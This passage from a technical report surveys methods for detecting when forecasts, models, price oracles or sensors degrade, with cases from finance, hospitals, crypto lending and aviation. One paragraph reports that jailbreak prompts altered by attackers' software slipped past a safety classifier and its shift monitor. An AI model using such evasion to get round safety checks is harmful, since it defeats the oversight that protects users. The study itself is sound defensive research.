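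Some users care more about the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported signals that are actually healthy. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, show that no detector with a finite average time to a false alarm can keep this rate below 100% in the worst case. If no signal has changed and the user waits for the first alarm, every report at that moment is false, even if the first alarm takes 10,000 observations on average.

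Their alternative, "error over patience", divides the false discovery rate by the expected length of monitoring. A shop that accepts a false discovery rate of 10% and expects to monitor for up to 1,000 days limits this ratio to 0.1/1000, or 0.0001. The agent then pools the evidence across products. A product reported alone needs a likelihood ratio of at least 300/0.0001, or 3 million. If thirty products pass together, each needs only 100,000. For the shop's forecasts, these thresholds mean delays of about 48 and 37 days. The lower threshold helps when one fault at a supplier degrades many forecasts at once.

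An agent with a reliable prior can use a simpler rule, a single threshold on the probability of change, like Shiryaev's. According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, this threshold also limits the share of false stops across any number of signals.

Often the shop doesn't need to control the false discovery rate. If wrongly pausing the bread forecast does the same harm whether or not the agent also pauses the milk forecast, the shop can set a separate threshold for each product, based on the harm that errors in its forecast would cause. The number of signals matters when false alarms use up a shared, limited resource, such as the time of the one person who reviews them.

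### Fund managers and trading predictors

Investors have long had to decide whether a poor run means a source of returns has degraded. Their outcomes arrive promptly but are much noisier than the shop's.

Philips, Yashchin and Stein (2003), in *Using Statistical Process Control to Monitor Active Managers*, applied CUSUM to monthly returns. They measured skill by the information ratio, a manager's average return above a benchmark divided by the volatility of that excess return. In their design, a good manager has an annual ratio of 0.5 and one with no skill has a ratio of zero. They disputed a common claim that it takes forty years to tell whether a manager beats the benchmark. At one setting, CUSUM detected a manager with no skill after 41 months on average, and one with a ratio of −0.5 after 25 months.

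At the same setting, a good manager set off a false alarm after 84 months on average, only about twice as long as it took to detect a manager with no skill. For the shop's forecast, a false alarm takes roughly 9,000 decisions and detection takes about 22. If half of an investor's managers are good and half have no skill, and the investor restarts the score after each alarm, about a third of the alarms will concern good managers. Philips and colleagues therefore proposed using the alarm to choose which managers to investigate. The figures for managers come from a statistical model of returns, so they show how fast the method can detect lost skill but not whether investors gain by acting on the alarms.

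Goyal and Wahal (2008), in *The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors*, examined what happened when investors did act, following about 3,400 pension plans and similar institutions through more than 8,700 hirings and 869 dismissals from 1994 to 2003. The institutions tended to hire managers after high excess returns, but those returns did not continue. They dismissed managers for several reasons, including poor performance. After dismissal, the managers' excess returns were mostly indistinguishable from zero, and in some cases positive. Where the data covered both a dismissal and the replacement, the institution would have done about as well by keeping the old manager.

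*Absence of Value* (Stewart, Neumann and colleagues, 2009), a larger study, found that institutional investment products that received new money went on to do worse than those from which investors withdrew money. It used about 80,000 annual observations from 1984 to 2007.

These results do not prove that the dismissed managers were skilled. Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, argue that a fund's returns depend on its size as well as its manager's skill, because good investment ideas run out as a fund grows. When investors withdraw money from a weak fund, its returns can recover. In that case, the later returns of dismissed and newly hired managers should look alike even if every dismissal was sensible. Carhart (1997), in *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance*, found that common risk factors and costs explained most of the persistence in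 fund returns, but not the strong, persistent underperformance of the worst funds.

Trading predictors offer clearer evidence of lasting degradation. A predictor is a measurable feature of a company, such as its recent return, that has forecast which shares will do better. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) compared the returns from trading on 97 published predictors in three periods: the years covered by the original study, the years between then and publication, and the years after publication. Compared with the first period, average returns were 26% lower in the second and 58% lower in the third. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% drop as an upper limit on how much of the original result came from chance and selective searching. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it.

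Researchers have since disputed how general the pattern is. *Anomalies across the Globe* (Jacobs and Müller, 2020) studied 241 predictors in 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Researchers also disagree about how many predictors were ever real. *Replicating Anomalies* (Hou, Xue and Zhang, 2020) reduced the influence of very small companies and found that 65% of 452 predictors failed a standard significance test. *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen, 2023) used a different statistical approach and concluded that most predictors do replicate.

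For a delegated agent, the main lesson of the manager studies is that the alternative may be no better. The shop's agent can do nothing and earn zero, but a pension plan that dismisses a manager usually hires another, often one chosen for a recent lucky run. An alarm about the current signal is a reason to switch only if the replacement is likely to do better after switching costs. When outcomes are as noisy as monthly returns, a bad run is often too little evidence to establish this, so investigating or reducing the stake makes more sense than dropping the signal.

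The predictor study suggests a different mistake, setting the healthy reference too high. Suppose the shop tries 20 forecasters on 50 decisions each, and every forecaster has a true accuracy of 85%. The best will score about 94% by luck. A detector that uses 94% as the healthy level will then flag the winner's usual 85% as degradation. The shop should set the reference using decisions made after it chose the forecaster.

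## Detecting degradation when outcomes are late or missing

The detectors described so far require the outcome of each batch, sold or unsold, before the agent makes its next decision. Most shops find out later. If outcomes arrive 30 decisions after the purchase, the CUSUM alarm takes about 52 decisions instead of about 22. With c = 3, the shop's loss before it stops using the signal rises from about 13 to about 31.

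Late outcomes can also arrive in a misleading order. The shop learns of a sale on the day it happens, but learns that a batch of yoghurt failed to sell only when it expires. The outcomes known so far therefore include too many sales, and a degraded forecast looks accurate at first. The agent can avoid this by judging only purchases old enough for all their outcomes to be known. It can also extrapolate from how outcomes usually accumulate, but Solozobov warns that this fails if the reporting pattern changes. Card fraud detection has the same problem with late outcomes, because customers take days or weeks to notice and report a charge they didn't make.

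### Tests on inputs

An agent without outcomes can still monitor the forecast's input data. Banks often use the population stability index, which sorts the data into bins and adds up (a − b) ln(a/b) across them, where b is a bin's share of the data in a reference period and a is its share now. Suppose half of a shop's orders used to be for chilled goods. The index is 0.17 if that share rises to 70% and 0.27 if it rises to 75%. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.2 is a significant shift. Solozobov points out that the rule has no theoretical basis or known error rate.

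The index also can't show whether the forecast has got worse. Solozobov tested this on 590,540 online card transactions from a six-month period, 3.5% of them fraudulent, by training a simple fraud model on the first 30 days and artificially changing the later data. One test added random noise to three of the 52 monitored inputs. The input monitor reached its maximum alarm level in the first 30-day window, but the model's F1 score, which combines the share of frauds it caught with the share of its fraud flags that were correct, was 0.179, compared with 0.178 without the noise. An agent that stopped on this alarm would have given up a signal that worked as well as before. By the fifth window, the noise was almost seven times as large and lowered the F1 score from 0.142 to 0.123. The input monitor had been at its maximum since the first window, so it couldn't show that the noise had become harmful.

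Another test left the inputs unchanged and relabelled a growing share of the frauds as honest transactions, which changed the relation between inputs and outcomes. By the fifth window the F1 score had fallen to 0.008, partly because frauds had become rarer. The monitors detected nothing in any of the five windows. Their readings were the same as with no change at all, because they received identical data in both cases. More generally, if the inputs and the model's outputs keep the same distribution, no calculation on them alone can reveal that they now lead to different outcomes. For example, a new bakery across the street can halve the shop's bread sales while the weather and the calendar, which the forecast uses, stay the same.

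### Estimating the errors

A monitor can also estimate the signal's errors, most simply from the signal's own confidence. If a forecaster gives each of 100 batches a 90% chance of selling, the shop should expect 10 to remain unsold. If the stated chances fall to 70%, it should expect 30. This works while the stated chances match the real ones. When the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, they no longer match, and the forecaster can remain confident while it is wrong, in which case the monitor underestimates the errors the agent needs to detect.

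In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict the deployed model's error from the input. Using labelled data from before deployment, they choose a cut-off above which the second model's predictions are good at picking out large errors. After deployment, they track the share of inputs above the cut-off with the kind of sequential test that Podkopaev and Ramdas use for observed errors. The test raises an alarm when that share has clearly risen by more than a set tolerance.

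This approach can ignore many harmless changes, such as a shift towards inputs that the first model handles well. It doesn't solve the problem of the new bakery, because the second model learned which inputs cause errors from the same old data. Zhang and colleagues also object that label-free methods rely on assumptions about calibration that are hard to check, and usually need many observations.

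Their own method, prediction-powered risk monitoring, published in February 2026, adds a few true outcomes. In their experiments, each step supplied one case with its true outcome and 15 without. A separate model guesses the outcomes, and the monitor computes:

estimated error rate = guessed error rate on the cases without outcomes + (true error rate − guessed error rate) on the cases with outcomes

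Suppose the guesses imply an error rate of 20% among 1,500 cases without outcomes. Among 100 cases with outcomes, they imply 18%, but the true rate is 26%. The guesses are 8 points too low there, so adding 8 points to the 20% gives an estimate of 28%. This correction makes the estimate right on average even when the guesses are poor. Poor guesses make the estimate noisier, so the method gives them less weight when they have recently matched the true errors poorly.

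In a test with increasingly noisy images, the error rate passed the tolerated level at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor using only true outcomes did so at about step 800. A label-free monitor raised no alarm during the period. In another test, a small language model began to receive harder questions, and its error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with the combined method and step 530 with true outcomes alone. With a stronger guesser, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the combined method raised the alarm at about step 450.

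So the extra 15 cases per step cut the delay by an eighth to a third. Zhang and colleagues got these delays while allowing a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is generous. The method also needs the cases with outcomes to be a random sample of current cases. The shop's early outcomes aren't, because they are mostly sales. The method suits signals that a person can check promptly for a fee, such as the answers a research agent gets from a database, because the owner can choose at random which ones to check.

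### Betting on ranks

Some input monitors offer the lifetime guarantee described earlier, a fixed limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The best-known is the conformal test martingale. It reduces each input to one number, such as the model's uncertainty about it, and ranks that number among the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so the rank, expressed as a fraction p between 0 and 1, averages ½.

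The monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and, before each input, bets on whether the rank p will be high or low. A bet of size η multiplies the wealth by 1 + η(p − ½). With η = 1, a rank of 0.9 multiplies it by 1.4 and a rank of 0.2 multiplies it by 0.7. While nothing changes, the factors average 1, so no betting strategy makes a profit on average. (A process with this property is a martingale.) The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the chance of such a wealth ever reaching 1/α is at most α. To keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%, the monitor raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 20. If a change pushes every rank to 0.9, a monitor betting with η = 1 raises the alarm after nine inputs.

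The ranking becomes less sensitive to a change over time because inputs from after the change join the set that later inputs are ranked against. Suppose the monitor has seen 50 inputs from before the change, and every input after it is higher than all of them. The first new input has a rank close to 1. After 50 new inputs, a typical rank is about 0.75, and after 450 it is about 0.55. A bet that earned 50% on the first new input earns only about 5% on a typical input after 450. If the monitor hasn't reached its threshold by then, it may never reach it.

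#### Fixed reference sets

Several methods from 2026 avoid this contamination by ranking every input against a fixed reference set. But if the reference numbers happen to be a little low, healthy inputs will rank high on average, and the monitor can accumulate winnings when nothing is wrong. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) describes a solution from Shaer and colleagues (2026), which deducts an amount from each bet in proportion to the bet's size and the reference set's margin of error. A bet then gains only if the rank differs from ½ by more than that margin. By a standard formula, the margin is about 4 percentage points for 1,000 reference numbers, 19 for 50, and 30 for 20. Since no rank can differ from ½ by more than 50 points, the deduction leaves little to win when the reference set is small. The formula also fails up to 5% of the time, so the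 overall false-alarm limit rises from 5% to almost 10%.

*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) replaces the tax with exact odds. For example, four reference numbers divide the scale into five gaps, and the first healthy input is equally likely to land in any of them. If it lands in the middle gap, that gap is probably wide, so the chance that the next input lands there rises to 2/6, and the chance for each other gap falls to 1/6. In general, with n reference numbers, the chance that the t-th input lands in a given gap is one more than the number of inputs already there, divided by n + t. Bets at these odds are exactly fair, so the 5% limit holds without the tax.

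They compared the methods on streams of photographs with severe artificial corruption from the first image onward. The table gives the number of images each method needed to detect the corruption in 80% of trials.

| Reference images | Growing reference set | Fixed set with tax | Fixed set with exact odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 176 | more than 5,000 | 28 |
| 30 | 61 | 3,757 | 23 |
| 50 | 40 | 94 | 20 |

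In simulations with 1,000 reference numbers, the exact-odds method needed only 10% to 23% fewer observations than the tax method. The choice of method therefore matters most to an owner with few known-good examples.

A small reference set limits every method of this kind, however long it runs. For a shift of half a standard deviation in normally distributed data, Kuang and Xia's formula gives a maximum detection chance of about 72% with 20 reference numbers and 97% with 50. Contamination is also still a problem, though a milder one, because the odds adapt to whatever arrives. With 50 reference numbers and a change at the start, the average payoff from the same bet falls to about a tenth by the 450th input. A bet on high or low ranks also misses a change that spreads the numbers out equally in both directions. Detecting that requires a separate bet on extreme ranks, and a monitor can split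 its initial wealth between the two bets.

Late changes are also harder to detect, because a monitor that keeps making small bets during a long healthy period loses wealth to the tax and has to win it back before it can raise an alarm. Liu and colleagues found that the median delay of the taxed method grew about ninefold when the change came after 4,000 healthy inputs. They instead divide the initial wealth among many possible starting times and don't bet each portion until its time comes, so the portion that starts just after the change has lost nothing. Their monitor was two to five times as fast as the older ones after 4,000 to 8,000 healthy inputs. As with the other lifetime guarantees, the delay still grows slowly the later the change comes, and they prove that no such monitor can avoid this.

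### Dependent data and mixed traffic

The 5% limit assumes that, without a change, the inputs were equally likely to arrive in any order. Real data often break this assumption, since one hot afternoon tends to follow another. In the October 2026 experiments by Han and colleagues, overlapping forecasts caused false alarms in nearly every simulated run. Han and colleagues also applied a conformal test martingale to forecasting errors on five real public records, including weather, road traffic and electricity use. All 180 of these runs crossed the alarm threshold, although at most 9 should have done so by chance under the 5% limit.

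The errors of forecasting models that never adjusted themselves also crossed the threshold in all 45 runs, so overlap and self-correction were not the only causes. Using only every 96th error reduced the share of sequences with an alarm from about 65% to about 4%, but this discards nearly all the data and does not restore any guarantee on real records. Some of the alarms may reflect genuine seasonal change, but an agent can't use a monitor that always raises an alarm to decide when to stop relying on a signal.

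Automatic responses to these alarms also did damage. In one set of 450 runs, an alarm reset part of the program that corrected the forecasts, and the program's errors grew out of control in 60 runs, compared with one run without the reset.

A practical alternative is to give up the lifetime guarantee and set the threshold by trial on known-good data. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, June 2026) tested this on four classifiers that score prompts for harmfulness, which an agent might use to decide what requests to refuse. Each stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a new source, such as reworded harmful requests or known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's rules). The monitor measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the latest 100 or 200 scores and the first scores in the stream.

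In 694 of 800 runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without a change. The other 106 runs involved false alarms, and the monitor never missed a change completely. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts. Averages by classifier and type of change ranged from 24 prompts for one classifier on jailbreaks to 94 for another on prompts in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore. The easiest change to detect for one classifier could be among the hardest for another, so a threshold tuned on one classifier may not suit another.

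These results reveal little about accuracy, because most of the new prompts were harmful and higher scores were often correct. Leong also tested 22 prompts that attackers' software had altered until one classifier rated them safe. The monitor on that classifier missed the change in 38 of 40 runs, because successful attacks produce the same low scores as harmless text.

Ordinary variety in harmless prompts also caused false alarms. One classifier's false-alarm rate was 4.3% on harmless prompts like those used to set its threshold, but 23.4% on a mixture of harmless chat, code and creative writing. Resetting the threshold on the mixture lowered that rate to 2.6%. A shop should likewise set its thresholds on data that include weekends, holidays and sales promotions.

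Comparing score windows also works poorly when a new source supplies only a small share of the prompts. In simulations, the new source had to supply about 20% of the prompts before this method detected the change 80% of the time. CUSUM could do this when the share was 4%, but it took about 930 prompts. Its false alarm rate on mixed traffic was near 100% in one run of the experiment and 6.6% in another, and Leong couldn't reconcile the two.

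### Fixed test queries for hosted models

When the signal comes from a language model on a supplier's servers, the agent's owner can write questions with known answers, send them at regular intervals and score the replies. Each score is an outcome available immediately, so the owner can again use the tests on observed errors. Chauvin and colleagues instead track token probabilities hourly, a method sensitive to almost any change in the model, harmless or not. The scores reflect only changes in quality, but scoring requires many more queries.

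Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults that intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's replies in August and early September 2025. One fault sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another corrupted the output, for example by putting Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The third, in the software that prepares the model to run on Google's chips, could drop the most probable next word from consideration.

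The routing fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% at its worst hour, on August 31, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Some users were affected more than others because follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one request misrouted. According to status notices quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, one Sonnet 4 problem lasted from August 5 to September 4, and another, which also affected Haiku 3.5, lasted from August 26 to September 5. A problem with Opus 4 and 4.1 lasted 56.5 hours. Anthropic announced fixes for all the causes on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), on September 12 and closed the incident on September 17.

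Anthropic's evaluations did not pick up what users were reporting. The company said this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task can still succeed. The faults also produced different symptoms on different hardware at different rates, which made the reports look like random, inconsistent decline. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had seen the problem. Afterwards, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

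The fewer requests a fault affects, the more test questions it takes to detect. Suppose a fault lowers accuracy on a set of test questions from 90% to 60%, and the owner wants an 80% chance of detecting it with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the fault affects every request, about ten questions are enough. If it affects 16% of requests, overall accuracy falls only to 85.2%, and the test needs about 270 questions. At 0.8%, it needs about 97,000. An owner who sends ten test questions an hour would take more than a day to detect the fault at 16% and more than a year at 0.8%.

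Test queries should also pass through the same system as real ones. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026) attributes the spring 2026 problems with Claude Code, mentioned earlier, to three changes in the product around the model. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the March 26 change, which was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. A test question sent directly to the model would never have triggered the bug. The owner would have had to start a session in the product, leave it for more than an hour and then continue the work.

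Users noticed the degradation before the company had an explanation. Fortune (2026) reported that users had cancelled subscriptions and that an executive at the chip maker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Complaints are late and unsystematic feedback, but in both incidents they were more sensitive than the supplier's tests.

Fixed test questions can detect changes in the model but not changes in the world. A model that still answers last year's questions perfectly may be wrong about current prices. The owner has to replace some questions regularly, and score old and new ones separately so that lower scores on harder questions aren't mistaken for a decline in the model.

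### The Epic sepsis model, and outcomes that change in response

Hospitals record outcomes, but often don't compare them with the signal until someone does a study. Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model against 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

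Epic's sepsis model scored a random hospital stay with sepsis higher than one without it 63% of the time, compared with 76% to 83% in Epic's own documents. At the alert level the researchers examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. The model found just 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time, the group an alert can help most. Throughout this period, it delivered scores in the normal format.

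One later failure could be detected without outcomes. In April 2020 the hospital switched the model off because the Covid-19 pandemic had changed the mix of patients, which was setting off spurious alerts, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021). A hospital can count the model's alerts every day, and a sudden rise is a good reason to investigate even before anyone knows how many were right.

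Measuring accuracy becomes harder once people act on the predictions. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. If doctors treat all 100 and prevent half of those cases, only 30 develop sepsis. The share of correct alerts appears to fall from 60% to 30%, although the model is as good as before. A detector based on observed errors would report a serious degradation, and more effective treatment would make the apparent drop larger.

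Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) describe this problem in *Prognostic Models Will Be Victims of Their Own Success, Unless…*. Retraining can make it worse. A model retrained on the new records will give lower scores to patients of the flagged type, because those records show that they rarely develop sepsis. Doctors then stop treating these patients early, and the preventable cases return.

Actions can also make a model look better than it is. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood test, and the order appears in the records that the model reads. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, counted only the Epic model's scores from before doctors had begun to act. On those scores, the model separated patients with and without sepsis about as well as chance, which suggests that much of its apparent skill had come from the doctors'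 own suspicions.

The shop's agent faces both effects. When the forecast predicts that milk will run out, the agent orders more, the milk doesn't run out, and the forecast appears wrong. When the agent orders a batch of biscuits based on the forecast, the shop may give them the best shelf, and they sell because of the shelf.

The cleanest remedy is to ignore the forecast in a small random share of decisions and judge it only on those. The shop might place its usual order for one product in twenty, whatever the forecast recommends. This slows detection, since a CUSUM that needs about 22 outcomes would take about 440 decisions. A hospital can't withhold treatment from patients it believes to be in danger, but it can record the model's scores for some weeks before showing them to doctors. This gives an estimate of accuracy that the alerts haven't affected. After the launch, it can record which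 alerts led to treatment, so that analysts can compare similar patients whom doctors did and did not treat. That comparison is weaker than a randomized one, because doctors usually choose whom to treat partly for reasons that the records don't contain.

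## Freshness limits and comparison with other sources

All the tests so far need either outcomes or a record of the signal from when it was good. A shop that has just hired its forecaster has neither, but its agent can still check whether the forecast is recent, whether the quantities are plausible and whether another source agrees. These checks take a few lines of code, and a harness can also run them on the results of a language model's queries.

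### Age limits

An agent with an age limit rejects any value whose timestamp is too old. The right limit depends on how fast the true value moves. If a price moves at random, its typical change grows with the square root of the elapsed time. If it typically moves 4% in a day and the agent can tolerate an error of 1%, the limit is (1/4)² of a day, or an hour and a half. If the market becomes four times as volatile, the limit shrinks to less than six minutes, so a limit chosen in a quiet month is much too loose in a crash.

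Lending protocols, which are blockchain programs that lend one digital currency against a deposit of another, depend heavily on freshness limits. They can't observe market prices directly, so they read them from a price oracle, a service that collects outside prices and writes them to the blockchain. Chainlink, which supplies many of these oracles, explains in its documentation that a feed publishes a new price when the market has moved by more than a set percentage (the deviation threshold) or when a set time (the heartbeat) has passed since the last update. In Chainlink's example for the currency ether, the threshold is 0.5%.

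While the feed works, an old price only means that the market has stayed within the threshold. A missed heartbeat means that something is wrong, but until then a dead feed looks exactly like a quiet market, and some heartbeats last several hours. Chainlink advises users to pause or change their mode of operation when a price is older than the heartbeat or than a limit of their own. Users also have to keep that limit up to date. Chainlink announced shorter heartbeats for nine feeds in *Lower Heartbeat and Deviation Thresholds on Select Arbitrum Data Feeds* (2026), and a user who kept the old limit would take longer than necessary to notice a dead feed.

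### The LUNA price in May 2022

When the digital currency LUNA collapsed in May 2022, Chainlink's price feed for it had a built-in minimum, meant to protect users from flash crashes and manipulation. At about 09:20 UTC on May 12, LUNA's price fell to that minimum and the feed stopped at $0.107. The lending protocol Venus kept accepting LUNA at $0.107 while the market price continued to fall. According to Venus's incident report, its team noticed the gap four hours later, when LUNA was trading at about $0.01. The team paused the whole protocol at about 15:15, nearly six hours after the feed stopped.

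According to The Record's *Collapse of Luna cryptocurrency leads to $11 million exploit on Venus Protocol* (2022), Venus first said that two accounts had deposited 230 million LUNA. The accounts borrowed about $13.5 million against these coins, which were worth over $24 million at the frozen price. At $0.01 each, the coins were worth only $2.3 million, so the borrowers had no reason to repay. Venus later put its shortfall at about $14.2 million. Another protocol, Blizz Finance, lost more than $8.3 million in the same way and shut down. Crypto.news' *Terra (LUNA) Fiasco* (2022) reports that, according to the Blizz team, attackers drained the protocol before the team could pause it because such changes required a waiting period.

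Chainlink said its circuit breaker had tripped automatically and that it had reminded protocols using the affected feeds to pause. But the protocols' code kept reading the last price, which was still in the usual format. An age limit of several hours might not have helped much, since LUNA lost 90% of its remaining value in about four hours. Comparing the feed with the price on any working exchange would have exposed the error sooner. Venus later planned alerts for price gaps and for feeds that stopped updating, a backup feed, and a way to pause one market without stopping the rest.

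Prices can also be stale after a restart. In October 2025, the derivatives exchange dYdX halted for about eight hours during a market crash. When trading resumed, some of the computers that run the exchange had not restarted their separate price service. According to dYdX's *October 2025* (2025), the exchange used stale prices until computers with more than 67% of the voting power were posting new prices. An agent that restarts after an outage should therefore check the age of every input before it acts.

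### Plausible ranges

A value with a recent timestamp can still describe the wrong thing. In May 2022, Mirror Protocol's price oracle reported about $9.80 for the original LUNA, which was worth about $0.0001, because it used the price of a new coin with the same name. Attackers borrowed more than $1 million against $1,000 of collateral, according to The Record's *Mirror Protocol suffers $2 million exploit after $90 million stolen in October* (2022). An age limit would have accepted the $9.80 price, but a limit on how far a price may jump between updates would have rejected it, since the error was nearly 100,000-fold.

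Most errors are smaller and hard to distinguish from extreme but correct values with a range check. LUNA's minimum price was a range check, and the true price fell below it. Chainlink now says that most of its feeds no longer use their built-in bounds and that users must choose their own.

A case from July 2026 shows how hard that choice can be. The firm TradeXYZ runs a contract on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid that tracks the share price of the South Korean chip maker SK Hynix. On July 28, in the first seconds of pre-market trading in Seoul, somebody sold one share for 1,272,000 won, about 30% below the previous close. TradeXYZ's oracle used this as the market price. *xyz:SKHYNIX Flash Crash on Hyperliquid*, a report by the crypto insurer Nexus Mutual, found that the system then forcibly closed the positions of 960 accounts, which lost about $17.3 million. The share price recovered within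 about two minutes.

TradeXYZ had an age limit that switched it to internal pricing after a gap of 30 seconds, but this price was only seconds old. Nexus Mutual faults the oracle for not checking the price against the previous close and for ignoring the size of the trade. A check against the close would have needed careful bounds. The trade was just inside the Korean market's own daily price limit, so a check using that limit would have accepted it. A tighter limit of 10% would have rejected the bad price, but also the real one that afternoon, because SK Hynix closed the regular session down 14.65%. Requiring a minimum trade size would have been a better way to separate the bad price from the real one.

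A range check can also do harm when its own settings are out of date. Aave, another lending protocol, accepts wstETH, a token that slowly gains value against the currency it represents. To stop borrowers from inflating that value, Aave caps it at a reference rate plus an allowance for growth since the reference date. In March 2026 an automated agent tried to update the reference, which had not changed for over a year. Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2026), by the firm that ran the agent, explains the error:

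- The stored reference was 1.1572, and the agent's target was 1.2282, the true rate seven days earlier.
- Aave's code allowed a rise of at most 3% every three days, so the reference reached only 1.1919.
- The agent still set the reference date to seven days earlier, so the code added only seven days of growth and produced a cap of 1.1939.

The true rate was about 1.229, so the cap pushed a correct price down by 2.85%, and Aave sold about $26 million of collateral belonging to 34 accounts. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026), by another of Aave's risk advisers, notes that this was the agent's first update and that comparing the new cap with the current rate beforehand would have revealed the mistake. Chaos Labs has since said it will add such a check. Some users suggested pausing forced sales whenever the cap lowers a price abnormally. Chaos Labs replied that this could defeat the purpose of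 the cap, which must be below a manipulated rate to reject it.

### Two sources and the Boeing 737 MAX

Comparing a signal with a second source can catch errors that are both recent and plausible. During the crash of October 2025, the crypto exchange Binance used its own order book to value the digital dollar USDe at $0.65 while it traded at $0.99 elsewhere, according to The Defiant's *The Ultimate 10/10 Crash Autopsy*. A comparison with outside prices would have shown that something was wrong. Bloomberg Government's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025) reports that Binance acknowledged technical issues during the crash and paid affected users about $283 million.

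An agent comparing two sources can tell when they disagree, but not which one is wrong. That is enough if the agent can safely do without both. Suppose the shop hires a second forecaster who is also right 90% of the time, with errors independent of the first's. They disagree on 18% of batches, and each is equally likely to be right when they do. With c = 3, a 50% chance of a sale is below the break-even accuracy of 75%, so the agent should buy only when both recommend it. It then earns 0.78 on average per batch that the first forecaster recommends, compared with 0.6 if it follows the first forecaster alone. With c = 1, the second opinion does not increase earnings, because the break-even accuracy is 50%.

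The agent can also count disagreements between the two forecasters, as it would count errors, without waiting for outcomes. If one forecaster's accuracy falls to 60%, the two disagree on 42% of batches instead of 18%.

Aircraft designers have used the same logic where errors can kill people. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a function called MCAS automatically tilts the tail's horizontal stabilizer to push the nose down when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. The plane has a sensor for this angle on each side, but the original MCAS relied on only one at a time. The US aviation regulator's *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA, 2020) describes how false readings from a single sensor activated MCAS on two flights. If the pilots countered the movement with their trim switches, MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds after they released the switches. Both planes crashed,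 killing 189 people in October 2018 and 157 in March 2019.

The aircraft's electronics stopped marking a sensor's readings as valid if they detected a broken circuit, but they could not detect bad calibration, so readings from a miscalibrated sensor still arrived marked "valid". Before the first crash, a repair had left a sensor miscalibrated, and nobody caught the error. Boeing had meant every 737 MAX to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but the warning worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display.

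The revised software reads both sensors and disables MCAS if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. Boeing based this limit on the sensors' tolerances and on brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the plane.

The computer doesn't need to identify which sensor has failed, because the plane can fly without MCAS. MCAS makes the control column feel heavier in a few extreme manoeuvres, as regulations require, and the FAA notes that the plane doesn't normally operate in those conditions. Comparing the sensors would still not reveal a fault if both were wrong by a similar amount. Boeing therefore also limited MCAS to one activation each time the angle becomes too steep, and capped its total movement so that pilots can keep control with the column alone.

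### Three sources and shared causes of error

When doing without the signal is dangerous or expensive, a third source lets the agent continue. The agent can follow the majority on yes-or-no answers and take the median, or middle value, of numbers, because one extreme reading can't move it far. If three forecasters predict sales of 40, 42 and 400 loaves, the median is 42 and the average is 161. Venus later adopted a mixture of these methods, collecting prices from several oracles and testing them against bounds before using one, according to the security firm OpenZeppelin.

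A vote helps much less if the sources tend to be wrong together. Suppose each source is wrong 10% of the time. Half of those errors come from a shared fault that makes every source wrong at once, and the other half are independent.

| | All errors independent | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Two sources both wrong | 1% | 5.3% |
| Majority of three wrong | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| Majority of nine wrong | 0.09% | 5.0% |

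If errors are independent, increasing the number of sources from three to nine cuts the error rate about thirtyfold, but the shared fault keeps the rate at 5% or higher however many sources are added.

TradeXYZ used a median of three inputs for SK Hynix, which failed because two of them depended on the same oracle price. The first was the oracle price itself, and the second was that price plus a slow-moving average of the gap between it and Hyperliquid's own order book. Only the third came entirely from the order book. When the oracle price dropped, the first two inputs dropped with it, and so did the median. Galaxy Research, part of an investment firm, argues that adding more oracles would not have helped, because every data provider was reading the same Korean trading venue. The main Korean exchange did not open for another hour.

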